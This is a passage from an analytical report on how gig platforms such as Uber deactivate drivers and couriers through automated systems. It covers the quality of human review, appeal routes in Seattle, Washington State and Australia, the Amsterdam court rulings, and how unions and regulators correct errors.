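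The best evidence from real work comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Software recommended candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could consider the list or ignore it and search the CV database themselves. After accounting for qualifications, the software alone produced the least gender-balanced lists. Recruiters working alone produced more balanced lists, especially when they deliberated more. Recruiters who considered the recommendations before running their own searches produced the most balanced lists.

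These recruiters had most of what a good reviewer needs. They were professionals with the final say, could search for information beyond the list, and typically viewed dozens of CVs for each job. The study measured fairness between men and women, not whether recruiters chose the right people. Recruiters also decided when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed.

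Better software can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who became inattentive when using AI. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 flags are false and alert reviewers clear 90% of those, so 30 innocent workers are punished. An update then cuts the false flags to 50, but reviewers have grown used to approving flags and clear only 20% of the false ones. Now 40 innocent workers are punished, 10 more than before the update.

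### The Ayyub case

People reviewed the deactivation of Umair Ayyub, the Uber Eats driver discussed earlier, but Uber's rules stopped them from considering most of what he told them.

He had worked through Uber in Canberra since 2018, completing more than 18,000 passenger trips and then 5,856 deliveries, with no recorded complaint about a defective order. According to HCAMag, Uber introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85% in late 2024 but did not tell him until 21 February 2025. He then received automated warnings and lost his access on 8 July.

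The rating came from customers and merchants, who could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Only 7.2% of deliveries received either. Of Ayyub's last 100 rated trips before Uber notified him that it might deactivate him, 20 were rated negatively, nine of them with no explanation. For another of the 20, a merchant complained of "no delivery bag", but Ayyub testified that he always used one, and Uber did not challenge his testimony.

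If 7.2% of his own deliveries received ratings, those 100 ratings represent roughly 1,400 deliveries, about 1.4% of which led to a thumbs down. His union gives a similar proportion in TWU (2026), 9 out of more than 700, presumably for a different period. Some customers who left no rating may have been unhappy, but unhappy customers are probably more likely to leave one. Suppose a courier disappoints 2% of customers, and half of those leave a rating but only 6.3% of satisfied customers do. About 7.2% of deliveries then receive a rating, and the courier scores 86%. If he disappoints 3%, his score falls to 80% and he would lose his job.

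Uber applied two tests that it never disclosed to drivers. One was a running score that began when Uber first notified a driver about his ratings, and the other required 85% approval over the last ten rated trips. A good courier can easily fail the ten-trip test by chance, as with the invented rating rule described earlier. The running score recovers slowly: a driver with 30 approvals from 40 ratings would need 27 more approvals in a row to reach 85%, which would take about 375 deliveries at Uber's rate of feedback. After his final warning, Ayyub's new ratings averaged 85.7%, but older ones kept his running score below the threshold.

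Software handled every step up to and including the preliminary notice of deactivation. A team in the Philippines or India then assessed his reply, but could consider only five prescribed matters. These did not include his explanations about parking in Canberra, traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings, which were the facts outside the data that a human reviewer is best placed to weigh.

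### Why the code required human judgment

Ayyub lost before a single member of the Fair Work Commission in January 2026, but three members upheld his appeal on 10 April. They applied the Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), which sets out the steps a platform must normally follow. After a warning, the platform may issue a preliminary notice if it "considers, on reasonable grounds" that deactivation is justified, for example because the worker has not fixed the problem within a reasonable time. A human representative must then consider the worker's response, and the platform must make any further inquiries the response reasonably warrants. The platform may end the worker's access only for a valid reason that it considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established.

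The bench held that this language implies weighing the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". That ruled out a fully automated preliminary notice. Software that compares a score with 85% does not decide whether a driver has had a reasonable time to improve or whether his ratings justify ending his work. Uber could object that the code uses the word "human" only for the later step, so its drafters presumably knew how to require a person, but somebody would still have to make those decisions.

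The later step did involve people, but it failed because they could not act on most of Ayyub's response. *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers* (Ittimani, 2026) reports that the bench called the approach "illogical and arbitrary". The bench also found that Uber had applied the threshold unreasonably, because drivers had received some of the ratings that counted against them before they knew about the standard. Uber had taken five weeks to tell Ayyub of a decision it made on 3 June, and its warnings had not mentioned that he could seek help from a union delegate or employee. The bench ordered Uber to reactivate him and told the two sides to discuss how much lost pay he should receive.

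The ruling departed from two earlier decisions that had accepted the 85% threshold. The drivers in those cases had represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had a union and a lawyer who could examine how the process worked. The full details of the review probably never came out in the earlier cases.

Human review does not have to favour the worker to satisfy the code. In May 2026 another bench refused an Uber driver permission to appeal over a deactivation that followed four complaints about his conduct. FairWorkMate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* reports that the original decision found that Uber had issued warnings and considered his responses. If a complaint would justify deactivation if true, and the worker does not answer it adequately, the code treats the reason as established, so a reviewer can uphold the deactivation without checking whether the complaint was true. However,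 *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) reports that in the same month the commission ordered Uber to reinstate a different driver because the company had told him too little about the allegations and had not investigated properly.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers in Britain and Portugal had already challenged Uber's account of its human reviewers under European data protection law. In 2021 the company told ITV that it deactivated accounts only after a human had examined the algorithm's decision, according to the HR news site UNLEASH (2021). If that was true, the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply.

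Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that on 4 April 2023 the court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic" act. The court also had no examples or figures showing what happened to drivers after an initial warning and a temporary block. If Uber had produced records of drivers the team had cleared, the review would have been much harder to call symbolic.

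So the court expected the company to show that its review was real. This is sensible because a driver cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków. Australia's code is weaker because it requires platforms to keep only the records of deactivation decisions that they consider reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance.

On the same day, the court ruled on drivers' requests for data from Uber and from Ola, another ride-hailing company. Across the three cases, the decisions that met the legal test for automation included allocating rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores", according to a press report reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind these decisions and to meaningful human review if they objected. A high fraud score can harm a driver before any human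 investigator gets involved, even though the score may look like only advice to the investigator.

The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain such decisions, as the EU agency Eurofound notes. An Uber spokesperson told Ittimani that the company's decisions are "never made lightly". The Australian transport union says Uber has introduced more human-led processes since drivers began winning cases in Australia. Neither statement shows how often human reviewers disagree with the software.

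### How to test whether review is real

The most obvious test is the overrule rate, the share of the machine's findings that reviewers reject. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI-written software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machone known to make errors is not reviewing, whatever the official process is. The overrule rate can also limit the share of errors that reviewers could be catching. If 34% of flags are wrong and reviewers overrule 2% of all flags, they clear at most 2/34, or about 6%, of the wrongly flagged workers.

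To use that ceiling, an employer has to know how many flags are wrong. Somebody has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flags, including ones that reviewers approved. An employer who suspects that hardly any are wrong will need a large sample. If 1% of flags were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding no errors in a sample of 300. In general, an employer needs about 3/q checks without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below q.

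A high overrule rate is harder to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate does not prove good oversight and recommends examining individual cases as well. The table shows why, using three invented reviewers who each receive a set of flags, 34% of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Flags overruled | Innocent workers cleared | Real breaches wrongly cleared | Share of penalties that are wrong |
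|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 2% | 2% | 2% | 34% |
| Rejects a third at random | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Checks the evidence | 34% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The second and third reviewers have the same overrule rate, but only the third makes the penalties any fairer.

The time spent on each case can show that reviewers did not check it properly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends allowing more time for each decision than a competent reviewer needs, and comparing the median review time with the time allowed. An employer can also measure how long a proper check takes. If it takes four minutes to watch a clip, read the driver's reply and check a phone record, a median of 20 seconds means that at least half the cases were not properly checked. A median of four minutes is weaker evidence, since a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else. The employer can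 learn more by checking whether reviewers spend longer on cases where the driver has sent evidence.

An employer can tell all three reviewers in the table apart by planting errors, which means mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary queue. For example, it could stage clips of drivers holding glasses cases and label the clips "handheld phone". It should plant real breaches too, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get full marks. Somebody must also make sure that no planted case leads to a real suspension.

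Small tests give only rough estimates. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. This can happen, for instance, if the planted errors are more obvious than natural ones. An employer can reduce this problem by testing reviewers on past cases in which later evidence cleared the worker.

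Some of the planted cases should include good explanations that have nothing to do with the recording. For example, a test of Uber's reviewers might have used a courier whose ratings fell because a road closure delayed his deliveries for a week. If the closure was not one of the five matters a reviewer could consider, even a careful reviewer would have failed the test, and retraining her would not have helped.

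## What happens when workers appeal?

Most app workers whose company upholds a deactivation can turn only to a court, a regulator or a private arbitrator. Seattle gave Uber and Lyft drivers another route in July 2021, and Australia did the same for many app workers in February 2025. In Seattle, about 80% of the drivers who had help from a union got their accounts back, but half of those waited 111 days or longer. The tribunal that hears the Australian cases does not seem to publish a comparable figure.

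### Seattle's Driver Resolution Center

Seattle's ordinance required Uber and Lyft to have just cause for deactivating a driver, the standard in most American union contracts, and let drivers take disputes to arbitration. It also created a Driver Resolution Center, run by the Teamsters-affiliated Drivers Union, to represent drivers.

Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, evaluated its work from July 2021 to January 2023. They analysed 1,420 cases, surveyed 134 drivers by phone and held focus groups with 16. According to Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, the union helped the researchers reach drivers but did not pay for the study. The University of Washington and New America, a think tank, funded it.

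More than half of the deactivations concerned minor matters, such as an expired for-hire licence, a scanned copy of a document uploaded instead of the original, or a false finding in an automated background check. About 44% concerned the safety of passengers or vehicles, including passenger complaints, reports of reckless driving and refusals to carry someone with a service animal. The researchers said that companies had deactivated some drivers for safety incidents that were not the drivers' fault, such as a collision with a drunk driver.

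Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* gives a finer breakdown for the 479 drivers whom the union represented in the first six months:

| Issue | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Background check | 27.4% |
| Customer complaint | 27.4% |
| Documents | 18.2% |
| Breach of terms or guidelines | 11.1% |
| Star rating | 5.6% |
| Everything else | 10.4% |

The pandemic nearly stopped King County's licensing process for four months, so some drivers could not get the permits they needed. An app that blocks a driver with an expired permit is applying its rule correctly, and no reviewer at Uber could have issued a new permit.

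### Why 80% is not an error rate

As with traffic appeals, the reversal rate depends on who appeals. In Seattle it also depended on which drivers the union agreed to represent, and a driver with a hopeless case was presumably less likely to get a lawyer. In the first six months, 2,962 drivers came to the centre for help of all kinds, and its staff identified 560 deactivations they considered unwarranted.

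Getting an account back does not always mean that the company had made a mistake. Uber can be right to block a driver whose licence has expired, and then reactivate him when he renews it. Uber told Yoon-Hendricks that safety regulations require it to restrict drivers whose documents are not in order.

These limits are easy to overlook when repeating the figure. Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) write at one point in *FareShare* that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal, which seems to include drivers who appealed to Uber or Lyft by themselves. Later they correctly restrict the figure to drivers who qualified for representation.

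The share of accounts won back also depends on when the cases are counted. By the end of 2021, the union had won back 140 accounts, equal to about 29% of the drivers it had represented. Many of the other cases were probably still open, since a driver who lost his account in October and waited 111 days would not have returned until the new year.

### The finding on race

Schwartz and colleagues found that drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. They inferred that the companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. This inference is sensible, because if a company needs less evidence to deactivate people from one group, more of those deactivations should be overturned on review.

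Lyft called the method flawed because the study covered only cases that went through the centre, and drivers can ask for a review in other ways. This is a serious objection to the finding on race, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company deactivates 100 white drivers and 100 drivers of colour. In each group, 60 are deactivated over paperwork and 40 over complaints. The centre wins 95% of paperwork cases and 60% of complaint cases. If all the drivers go to the centre, 81% of each group are reactivated.

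Suppose that 40 of the white drivers sort out their paperwork by phoning the company. The centre then sees only 20 white drivers with paperwork problems and 40 with complaints against them, and it wins about 72% of their cases. It still wins 81% of the cases for drivers of colour, although the company deactivated both groups for the same reasons.

Something like this could have happened in Seattle. In Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023), 83% of the surveyed drivers did not speak English as their first language, and the researchers said such drivers can find the companies' call centres and offices particularly hard to deal with. If so, drivers of colour were still at a disadvantage, but because of the companies' help desks rather than their deactivation decisions. The union's press release announced "widespread racial bias" in terminations, which went further than the evidence. To separate the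 two explanations, researchers would need the companies' records of drivers who never came to the centre.

Bias could also enter through the complaints. Many drivers in the focus groups said they had lost access over complaints that were fabricated, retaliatory or racially motivated.

### When the company says its decision is final

In one of the union's cases, a couple from Gambia had bought a $50,000 car, which they planned to drive in shifts. The ride-hailing company deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple checked their papers and found that the mechanic who inspected the car had written its model year as 2021 instead of 2022. He issued a corrected form, which they submitted with an explanation through the company's internal appeal. The company replied that it had reviewed the account carefully and that its decision was final. A union representative then presented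 the same evidence, and the company restored the account and apologised.

Other drivers did not know what they had to disprove. An Afghan driver learned through the union's lawyers that the company had deactivated him over a driving incident on a weekday. He had driven only at weekends and could prove it. A driver from Somalia spent five months asking for a reason before the company told him that customers had complained. When the union asked, it learned that the real reason was a document.

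The union picked these cases for a report to the city that funds it, so they are probably not typical. But they help explain why a representative can win with evidence that has already failed in an internal appeal, because someone at the company has to go back and check the original accusation. Even the union had trouble getting details. Companies often cited only a "violation of community guidelines", without a date or an incident, and the union found that they gave less information than it had expected under the ordinance.

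Surveys by advocacy groups have found similar problems elsewhere. One by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, summarised in Khafagy (2025), *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, found that most of the drivers who had lost their accounts had received no prior notice and could not appeal successfully. In California, the Asian Law Caucus and a drivers' group found that one in four drivers who had experienced bias from customers had not complained because they did not know how. Nicole Moore, president of the drivers' group, called the companies' appeals "an exercise in wearing people down until they give up".

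Drivers with bad experiences are probably more willing to answer such surveys, so the surveys can't establish how often internal appeals succeed. The Seattle survey also contains an uneven comparison. It found that 80% of drivers could reach a helpful person at the union's centre, and that only 23% of those strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with Uber and Lyft. The 23% excludes drivers who merely agreed, so the gap may look wider than it is.

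### Washington State's appeal agreements

A state law that Uber, Lyft and the union all supported replaced Seattle's system in January 2023. Each company must now agree an appeal procedure with a statewide Driver Resource Center, which the Drivers Union also runs. *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, from the state's labour department, describes Uber's procedure. Uber has two weeks to answer a driver's request for information, and the two sides have 30 days to settle informally. If they don't settle, Uber must show just cause in a formal process with a third party. The law provides for a panel that includes a neutral member and can order back pay.

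Organisers told Rao and colleagues that most cases settle before they reach the panel. A field representative first interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it deactivated the driver. One organiser said they had wanted something like a night court because they expected so many cases. By the November 2024 interview, the union had counted more than 1,400 reactivated drivers and $3.5 million in payments.

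Washington L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* lists allegations that drivers cannot appeal, including discrimination, harassment, physical or sexual assault, and wilful or knowing fraud. Drivers also cannot appeal suspensions of less than three consecutive days. An exception for serious allegations makes sense, since a passenger who reports an assault may not want to face a hearing. But the exception depends on what the company alleges, even if the allegation is false. The Gambian couple's only mistake was to trust a mechanic's form, yet a company that called this deliberate fraud could argue that they had no right to appeal.

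### What a successful driver gets back

To calculate lost pay, the union divides the driver's earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation by 84 to get a daily average, then multiplies this by the number of days without access. A driver who had earned $12,600 would average $150 a day, so 111 days would come to $16,650 before interest. The rules also set a fallback of $200 a day in case the company refuses to provide earnings records or to accept the driver's own.

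Drivers have recovered much less than this on average. If the 1,400 reactivated drivers had shared the $3.5 million equally, each would have received $2,500, or about 17 days' pay at $150 a day. Some may have lost only a few days, and some will have got their accounts back without any payment because an expired document was their own responsibility. But drivers who need to work again quickly can't easily hold out for the full amount. In the Seattle survey, 87% said they relied on their driving income for basic needs.

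Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when, in September 2022, he stopped to let out a drunk passenger who had been sick in his car. By his account, the passenger and her friend attacked him, he drove off, and they called the police. Officers soon dropped the case, but Uber had already deactivated his account. He said Uber did not respond to his enquiries until the following March, when the centre was helping him, and did not restore his account until August. He kept driving for Lyft in the meantime, but had so much less work that he compared it to a part-time job.

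Deactivated drivers may also lose access to the app pages that show their past earnings. Rao and colleagues built FareShare, a tool for the union that imports trip records and calculates lost pay. They estimate that it could cut the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. Drivers opened 178 accounts in a three-month trial. They had to connect their Uber or Lyft accounts to outside software to use the tool, and many were wary because they feared that the company would retaliate. Security warnings from the platforms also frightened some drivers.

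### Seattle's law for other app workers

Seattle passed a second law in 2023 to cover other app workers, such as couriers for Uber Eats and Instacart. Since January 2025, companies have had to publish deactivation policies that are reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Before most deactivations, they must notify the worker and let them see the records behind the decision. They must also have a procedure for workers to challenge the decision.

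A worker who challenges a deactivation under this law still has to persuade the company. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Deactivation Compliant*, a page with the city's complaint form, explains that the office can enforce only certain procedures until 31 May 2027. Until then, the office can do little if a company sends a proper notice, provides its records and then rejects a good explanation. A worker might try to sue, and the office's *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* includes a note on small claims court.

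Even limited enforcement has helped some workers. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that 249 workers had asked about the law by March 2026. The office had helped more than 30 of them get their accounts back and had made a company repeat the process correctly in more than 20 instances. Dividing 30 by 249 would not give a success rate, because some of the 249 only wanted information.

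Seattle may have better figures. Companies had to send the city their first records by 31 July 2025 and further records every quarter, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The office's *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* covers details such as workers' preferred languages and how to count the length of a deactivation. The city does not appear to have published the results. If it did, outsiders could check, for instance, whether workers who prefer Somali or Spanish stay deactivated longer than English speakers.

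Uber and Instacart sued to block the law, arguing that it was too vague and violated their freedom of speech by forcing them to publish policies. In March 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. It held that the law regulates account deactivation, which is conduct rather than protected speech, and that an ordinary person can understand which grounds relate to safety and efficiency. The ruling upheld a refusal to suspend the law during the case, so the companies could still pursue their suit. A municipal law on rideshare deactivation is now before the Second Circuit, which covers New York and does not have to follow the Ninth.

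### How Australia's system works

Australia's law covers self-employed app workers who meet at least two of several tests, such as having little bargaining power or earning no more than an employee would for similar work. It applies to deactivations since 26 February 2025. The worker must have used the platform regularly for at least six months and must apply to the Fair Work Commission within 21 days.

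The claim fails if the platform followed the official deactivation code, which requires the human decision that Umair Ayyub did not properly get. Otherwise, the commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's conduct or capacity, which steps of the code it followed, and anything else that seems relevant. A deactivation for serious misconduct is not unfair. A suspension of up to seven business days is also not unfair if the platform reasonably believes, for example, that it needs the time to investigate a danger to passengers or suspected fraud.

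The commission can order a platform to reactivate a worker and to make up lost pay, taking into account what the worker earned elsewhere. It cannot award any other compensation. Since it can order lost pay only together with reactivation, a courier who has found a better job and no longer wants the account may have little to gain from a claim.

### The Hotak case

Uber argued that this link between the two orders meant it did not have to pay a driver it had already reactivated. The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) describes how Hotak, an Uber driver, picked up three passengers in Adelaide late one night in March 2025. He said he had told them to stop using drugs and leave the car, and that they had attacked him from behind. The passenger who had booked the trip told Uber that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having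 a weapon. He had called the emergency number immediately and reported the attack at a police station.

Uber deactivated a worker's account on 8 April. He applied to the commission the next day, and two weeks later his representative filed a new application. On 19 May, just before its response was due, Uber restored his access. It conceded that it could not show the deactivation had been fair, but argued that the commission had nothing left to order because his account was active again. According to a case summary on Mondaq, Uber's position was that the commission's jurisdiction had "disappeared".

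The Transport Workers' Union, which represented Hotak, answered that if reactivation ended a claim, a platform could keep someone out of work for months and avoid paying by reactivating him the day before the ruling. It added that the law's exception for suspensions of up to seven business days would then be pointless. The suspension had also interrupted the six months of regular work that Hotak needed for protection, so by the union's reasoning, Uber could have deactivated him again the next day and left him with no claim.

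In September 2025 three members of the commission ordered his reactivation and told the two sides to work out his lost pay. He was already driving, but the law defines reactivation as restoring the worker to the position he would have been in without the deactivation. This gives platforms a reason to correct mistakes early, because the lost pay they owe grows while they wait. In a later Fair Work Commission case, a platform reactivated a worker after 67 days and did not try to defend the deactivation.

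The amounts can still be modest. Fair Work Mate reports that in 2026 the commission ordered Uber to pay one driver A$10,609.53. Uber had suspended him from November 2025 to July 2026, so the payment came to roughly A$1,300 a month. He also drove for Didi, a rival app, and Uber had argued that he had lost no income.

### A courier who could not identify his accuser

Zeeshan Khan, an Uber Eats courier, lost his access in July 2025 after two customers accused him of sexual misconduct, 11 months apart. The first said he had offered money for a kiss and refused to leave. The second said he had asked at one in the morning whether she was alone, and wanted her Snapchat name.

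When Uber phoned Khan about the second complaint, the caller gave him only the date and would not say whether the customer was a woman. Khan described a delivery to a man who seemed drunk and angry. The complaint came from a woman, so he was probably defending himself over a different delivery. Uber had a reason to withhold details, because a courier knows where his customers live, but an answer about the wrong customer didn't help Khan defend himself or help Uber find out whether he was dangerous.

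In the Fair Work Commission case *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), Commissioner Sloan found that Uber Eats had not complied with the code and that Khan's deactivation was unfair, and ordered reactivation and lost pay. Before it spoke to Khan, the company had told the customer that the behaviour complained of "will not be tolerated". Shortly after midnight on 20 July, it restored his account with a warning. About 13 hours later, it suspended him again and sent a preliminary deactivation notice based on the same two complaints.

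### How often do Australian workers win?

Many claims fail, often without a ruling on whether the deactivation was fair. Fair Work Mate reports that the commission rejected a claim against Amazon because the worker had not used its delivery platform regularly for six months, and another against Uber because the company had deactivated the driver in 2020, long before the law applied. In FairWorkMate's *Application by Simarjot Kaur* (2026), the applicant had not completed the form or paid the fee, and did not answer the commission's messages.

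Published rulings cannot provide a reversal rate, because most disputes probably never reach a ruling. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* counts 4,841 new unfair dismissal claims by ordinary employees in three months, but has no line for deactivations. In that period the commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. It closed about 190 cases by a decision of some kind, many on technical grounds, and another 4,030 without one. Those 4,030 presumably include both settled and abandoned claims. If deactivation claims follow a similar pattern, published rulings cover fewer than one in 20.

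Employees who win usually get money instead of their jobs back. The commission ordered reinstatement six times in those three months and compensation 24 times. Employees also wait an average of 110.5 days for a decision after applying, almost as long as Seattle's drivers did.

### Does it help to have a representative?

Ayyub had a union and a lawyer, unlike the drivers who had lost before him. Fair Work Mate notes that the Uber driver mentioned earlier, whose claim failed after three complaints, submitted only his application form. The commission found that Uber had followed the code. A representative would have known to send a statement and ask for Uber's records, though it is impossible to say whether that would have changed the result.

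Some workers now use AI in place of a lawyer. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’* quotes a commission official, Mr Furlong, who said that self-represented claimants had increased rapidly since early 2025 and often relied on AI-generated content. He was talking about employees, but app workers also use AI this way. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) describes a challenge built on AI-assisted arguments. The court found that the arguments disclosed no jurisdictional error, meaning a mistake by the decision-maker about the limits of its legal powers. An argument that Uber had treated the driver badly could be true without showing such an error.

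Neither country's results isolate the effect of representation, because unions choose whom to help, and the drivers who seek them out may be better organised or more confident that they are right. A union with more good cases than lawyers could assign the lawyers by lottery, then compare the results of drivers who got one with those who did not. Until then, the best evidence comes from cases like the Gambian couple's, where only the person presenting the facts changed.

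### Do appeals put unsafe drivers back on the road?

Uber says that they do. After an Australian commissioner refused to rely on its speed records, Uber raised its concerns with Safe Transport Victoria, a state regulator, according to So. Lyft told Yoon-Hendricks that it aims to deactivate drivers only to protect the community, because unnecessary deactivations hurt its business. The companies' argument is strongest in cases like Khan's. If both customers were telling the truth, Uber's poor handling of the complaints has sent a man who harasses women back to their doors at night.

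The Drivers Union replies that most deactivations have nothing to do with such dangers. Its president, Peter Kuel, says that drivers routinely lose their livelihoods for arbitrary reasons. In the union's first six months, 85.9% of the drivers it represented faced no allegation of egregious misconduct, and 3.2%, or about 15 people, were accused of sexual or violent misconduct. The exclusions in Washington's law and the seven-day suspensions in Australia's also give companies some room to act in serious cases.

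This is a good defence of having an appeal system, but it doesn't answer Uber's worry about the remaining few, who could do most of the harm. The Seattle focus groups provide a stronger reply. Drivers there said fear of deactivation led them to underreport unsafe conditions. Abdella said most drivers put up with abuse because they have little protection if the passenger complains. If a driver keeps quiet about a violent passenger, the next driver may pick up the same person without warning.

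When the only fault is procedural, a tribunal could give the driver a fair hearing without reactivating him by ordering the company to run the process again, as Seattle's labour office has done. In Khan's case, Uber could have told him enough about the delivery to answer the complaint, had someone new decide, and paid him for the time he was suspended. Australia's law has no obvious place for such an order, since its main remedy is reactivation.

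The companies could also test their claim by comparing complaints about reinstated drivers with complaints about similar drivers who had never lost access. They do not appear to have published such a comparison. The comparison would work better for speeding than for serious assaults, which are rarer. If one driver in 500 were involved in a serious assault each year, we would expect about three cases a year among Washington's 1,400 reinstated drivers. If those drivers were twice as dangerous as others, we would expect about six, which is still too few to rule out chance.

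## Can unions, auditors and regulators correct errors that individual appeals miss?

Unions, auditors and regulators can correct errors that individual appeals miss, but they stop a faulty practice more often than they repay the people it harmed. The main exception so far is New York City's settlement with Uber Eats in January 2026, which offered thousands of deactivated couriers their accounts back. European regulators have imposed much larger penalties, but the fines go to the state, and workers have to claim compensation separately.

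### Why winning an appeal can leave the fault in place

Suppose an update to one model of cab camera, fitted to a third of a company's vans, leads to 150 wrongful suspensions. If 15 of those drivers appeal and 12 win, the other 138 are still punished and the cameras keep making the same mistake. The 15 appeals may go to ten different managers, none of whom sees enough of them to suspect the cameras.

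If one union representative handled all 15, along with five appeals about other models, three-quarters of her cases would come from a third of the vans. If the model made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 6,000. She could then press the company to withdraw the update. But she would need the company's records to find the 135 drivers who never appealed, and a way to make the company pay them.

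An organisation may prefer to make exceptions for a few people rather than change its system. In their study of disputes over AI, Pi and colleagues describe how Arkansas did this after an algorithm cut disabled people's home-care hours, while resisting an audit or a change to the algorithm. Many people also don't know they can object. A survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

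### Union contracts and arbitration

A union can negotiate rules on evidence before an employer accuses anybody. The Teamsters' national contract with the parcel company UPS, which covers about 340,000 workers, has long barred UPS from dismissing a driver solely on GPS data. The company must confirm any breach of the rules by direct observation or other evidence. The 2023 agreement also restricted cameras that face the driver.

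Requiring a second source can remove most false accusations if the source is independent. The imaginary camera described earlier produced 1,900 correct flags and 998 false ones when 0.2% of drivers broke the rule. If a second source confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the company would act on 1,710 correct flags and about 50 false ones. The share of false flags would fall from 34% to about 3%, but 190 correctly flagged breaches would go unpunished.

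The UPS rule has an exception for dishonesty, which is a large gap because companies often use location data to accuse drivers of lying about where they were. Neither side has published how many dismissals the rule has prevented, so the case for it rests on argument rather than data.

If a company breaks such a rule, the union can take a single grievance to arbitration on behalf of everyone affected. The arbitrator can order the company to stop and to repay lost wages. But arbitrators' written decisions belong to the union and the company, and publishers print only some of them, so nobody can calculate how often unions win disputes over camera or GPS evidence.

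Changing a monitoring practice does not always help workers who have already been disciplined because of it. The brewer Anheuser-Busch disciplined 16 workers in St. Louis after filming them with hidden cameras. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ruled in 2004 that the company should have bargained with the union before installing the cameras, but the Board refused to undo the discipline. The cameras had caught these workers breaking the rules, so the refusal is easier to defend than it would be for workers flagged by mistake.

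Unions can also sue. Houston's school district judged teachers partly by scores from a private company, SAS, whose software estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The teachers' federation sued in 2014. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's score. An individual appeal was therefore unlikely to succeed, even if the teacher proved the data were wrong. Under a settlement in October 2017, according to Pi and colleagues, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not challenge them. The teachers won this change without showing how many scores had been wrong.

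Bloomberg Government's *Uber Bypasses California Employee Carve-Out Law, Suit Says* (2026) reports on a newer case. Rideshare Drivers United, which says it represents 20,000 drivers, sued Uber in California in April 2026 for failing to provide a way to appeal deactivations. The group wants the court to make Uber treat drivers as employees, which would cost the company much more than hearing appeals.

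### Pooling workers' data

European data protection law lets anyone request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. One driver's file may show only that a score fell on a particular date. With hundreds of files, researchers can check whether scores fell for everyone that day, or only for drivers with a certain phone or in a certain city.

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, helps drivers make these requests and combines the results. It supported the Amsterdam cases in which drivers won, in April 2023, the right to an explanation of Uber's automated decisions. That October, a court found that Uber still had not properly explained its decisions to two of them and owed €584,000 in penalty payments. Nearly three years after suing, the drivers were still arguing about information they needed to contest their deactivations.

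Companies can make data requests tedious enough to discourage people. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 partly because it had obstructed drivers' efforts to exercise their privacy rights, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. If a driver gives up halfway, she has less evidence for her own case and the pooled data is less complete.

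Pooled data have been more useful for studying pay. Researchers at Oxford University worked with the foundation to analyse about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. According to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*, they found that many drivers earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer, so the average loss might not apply to all drivers. Comparing the same drivers before and after the change reduces this problem, but cannot rule out other causes of the fall in pay, such as more drivers competing for trips.

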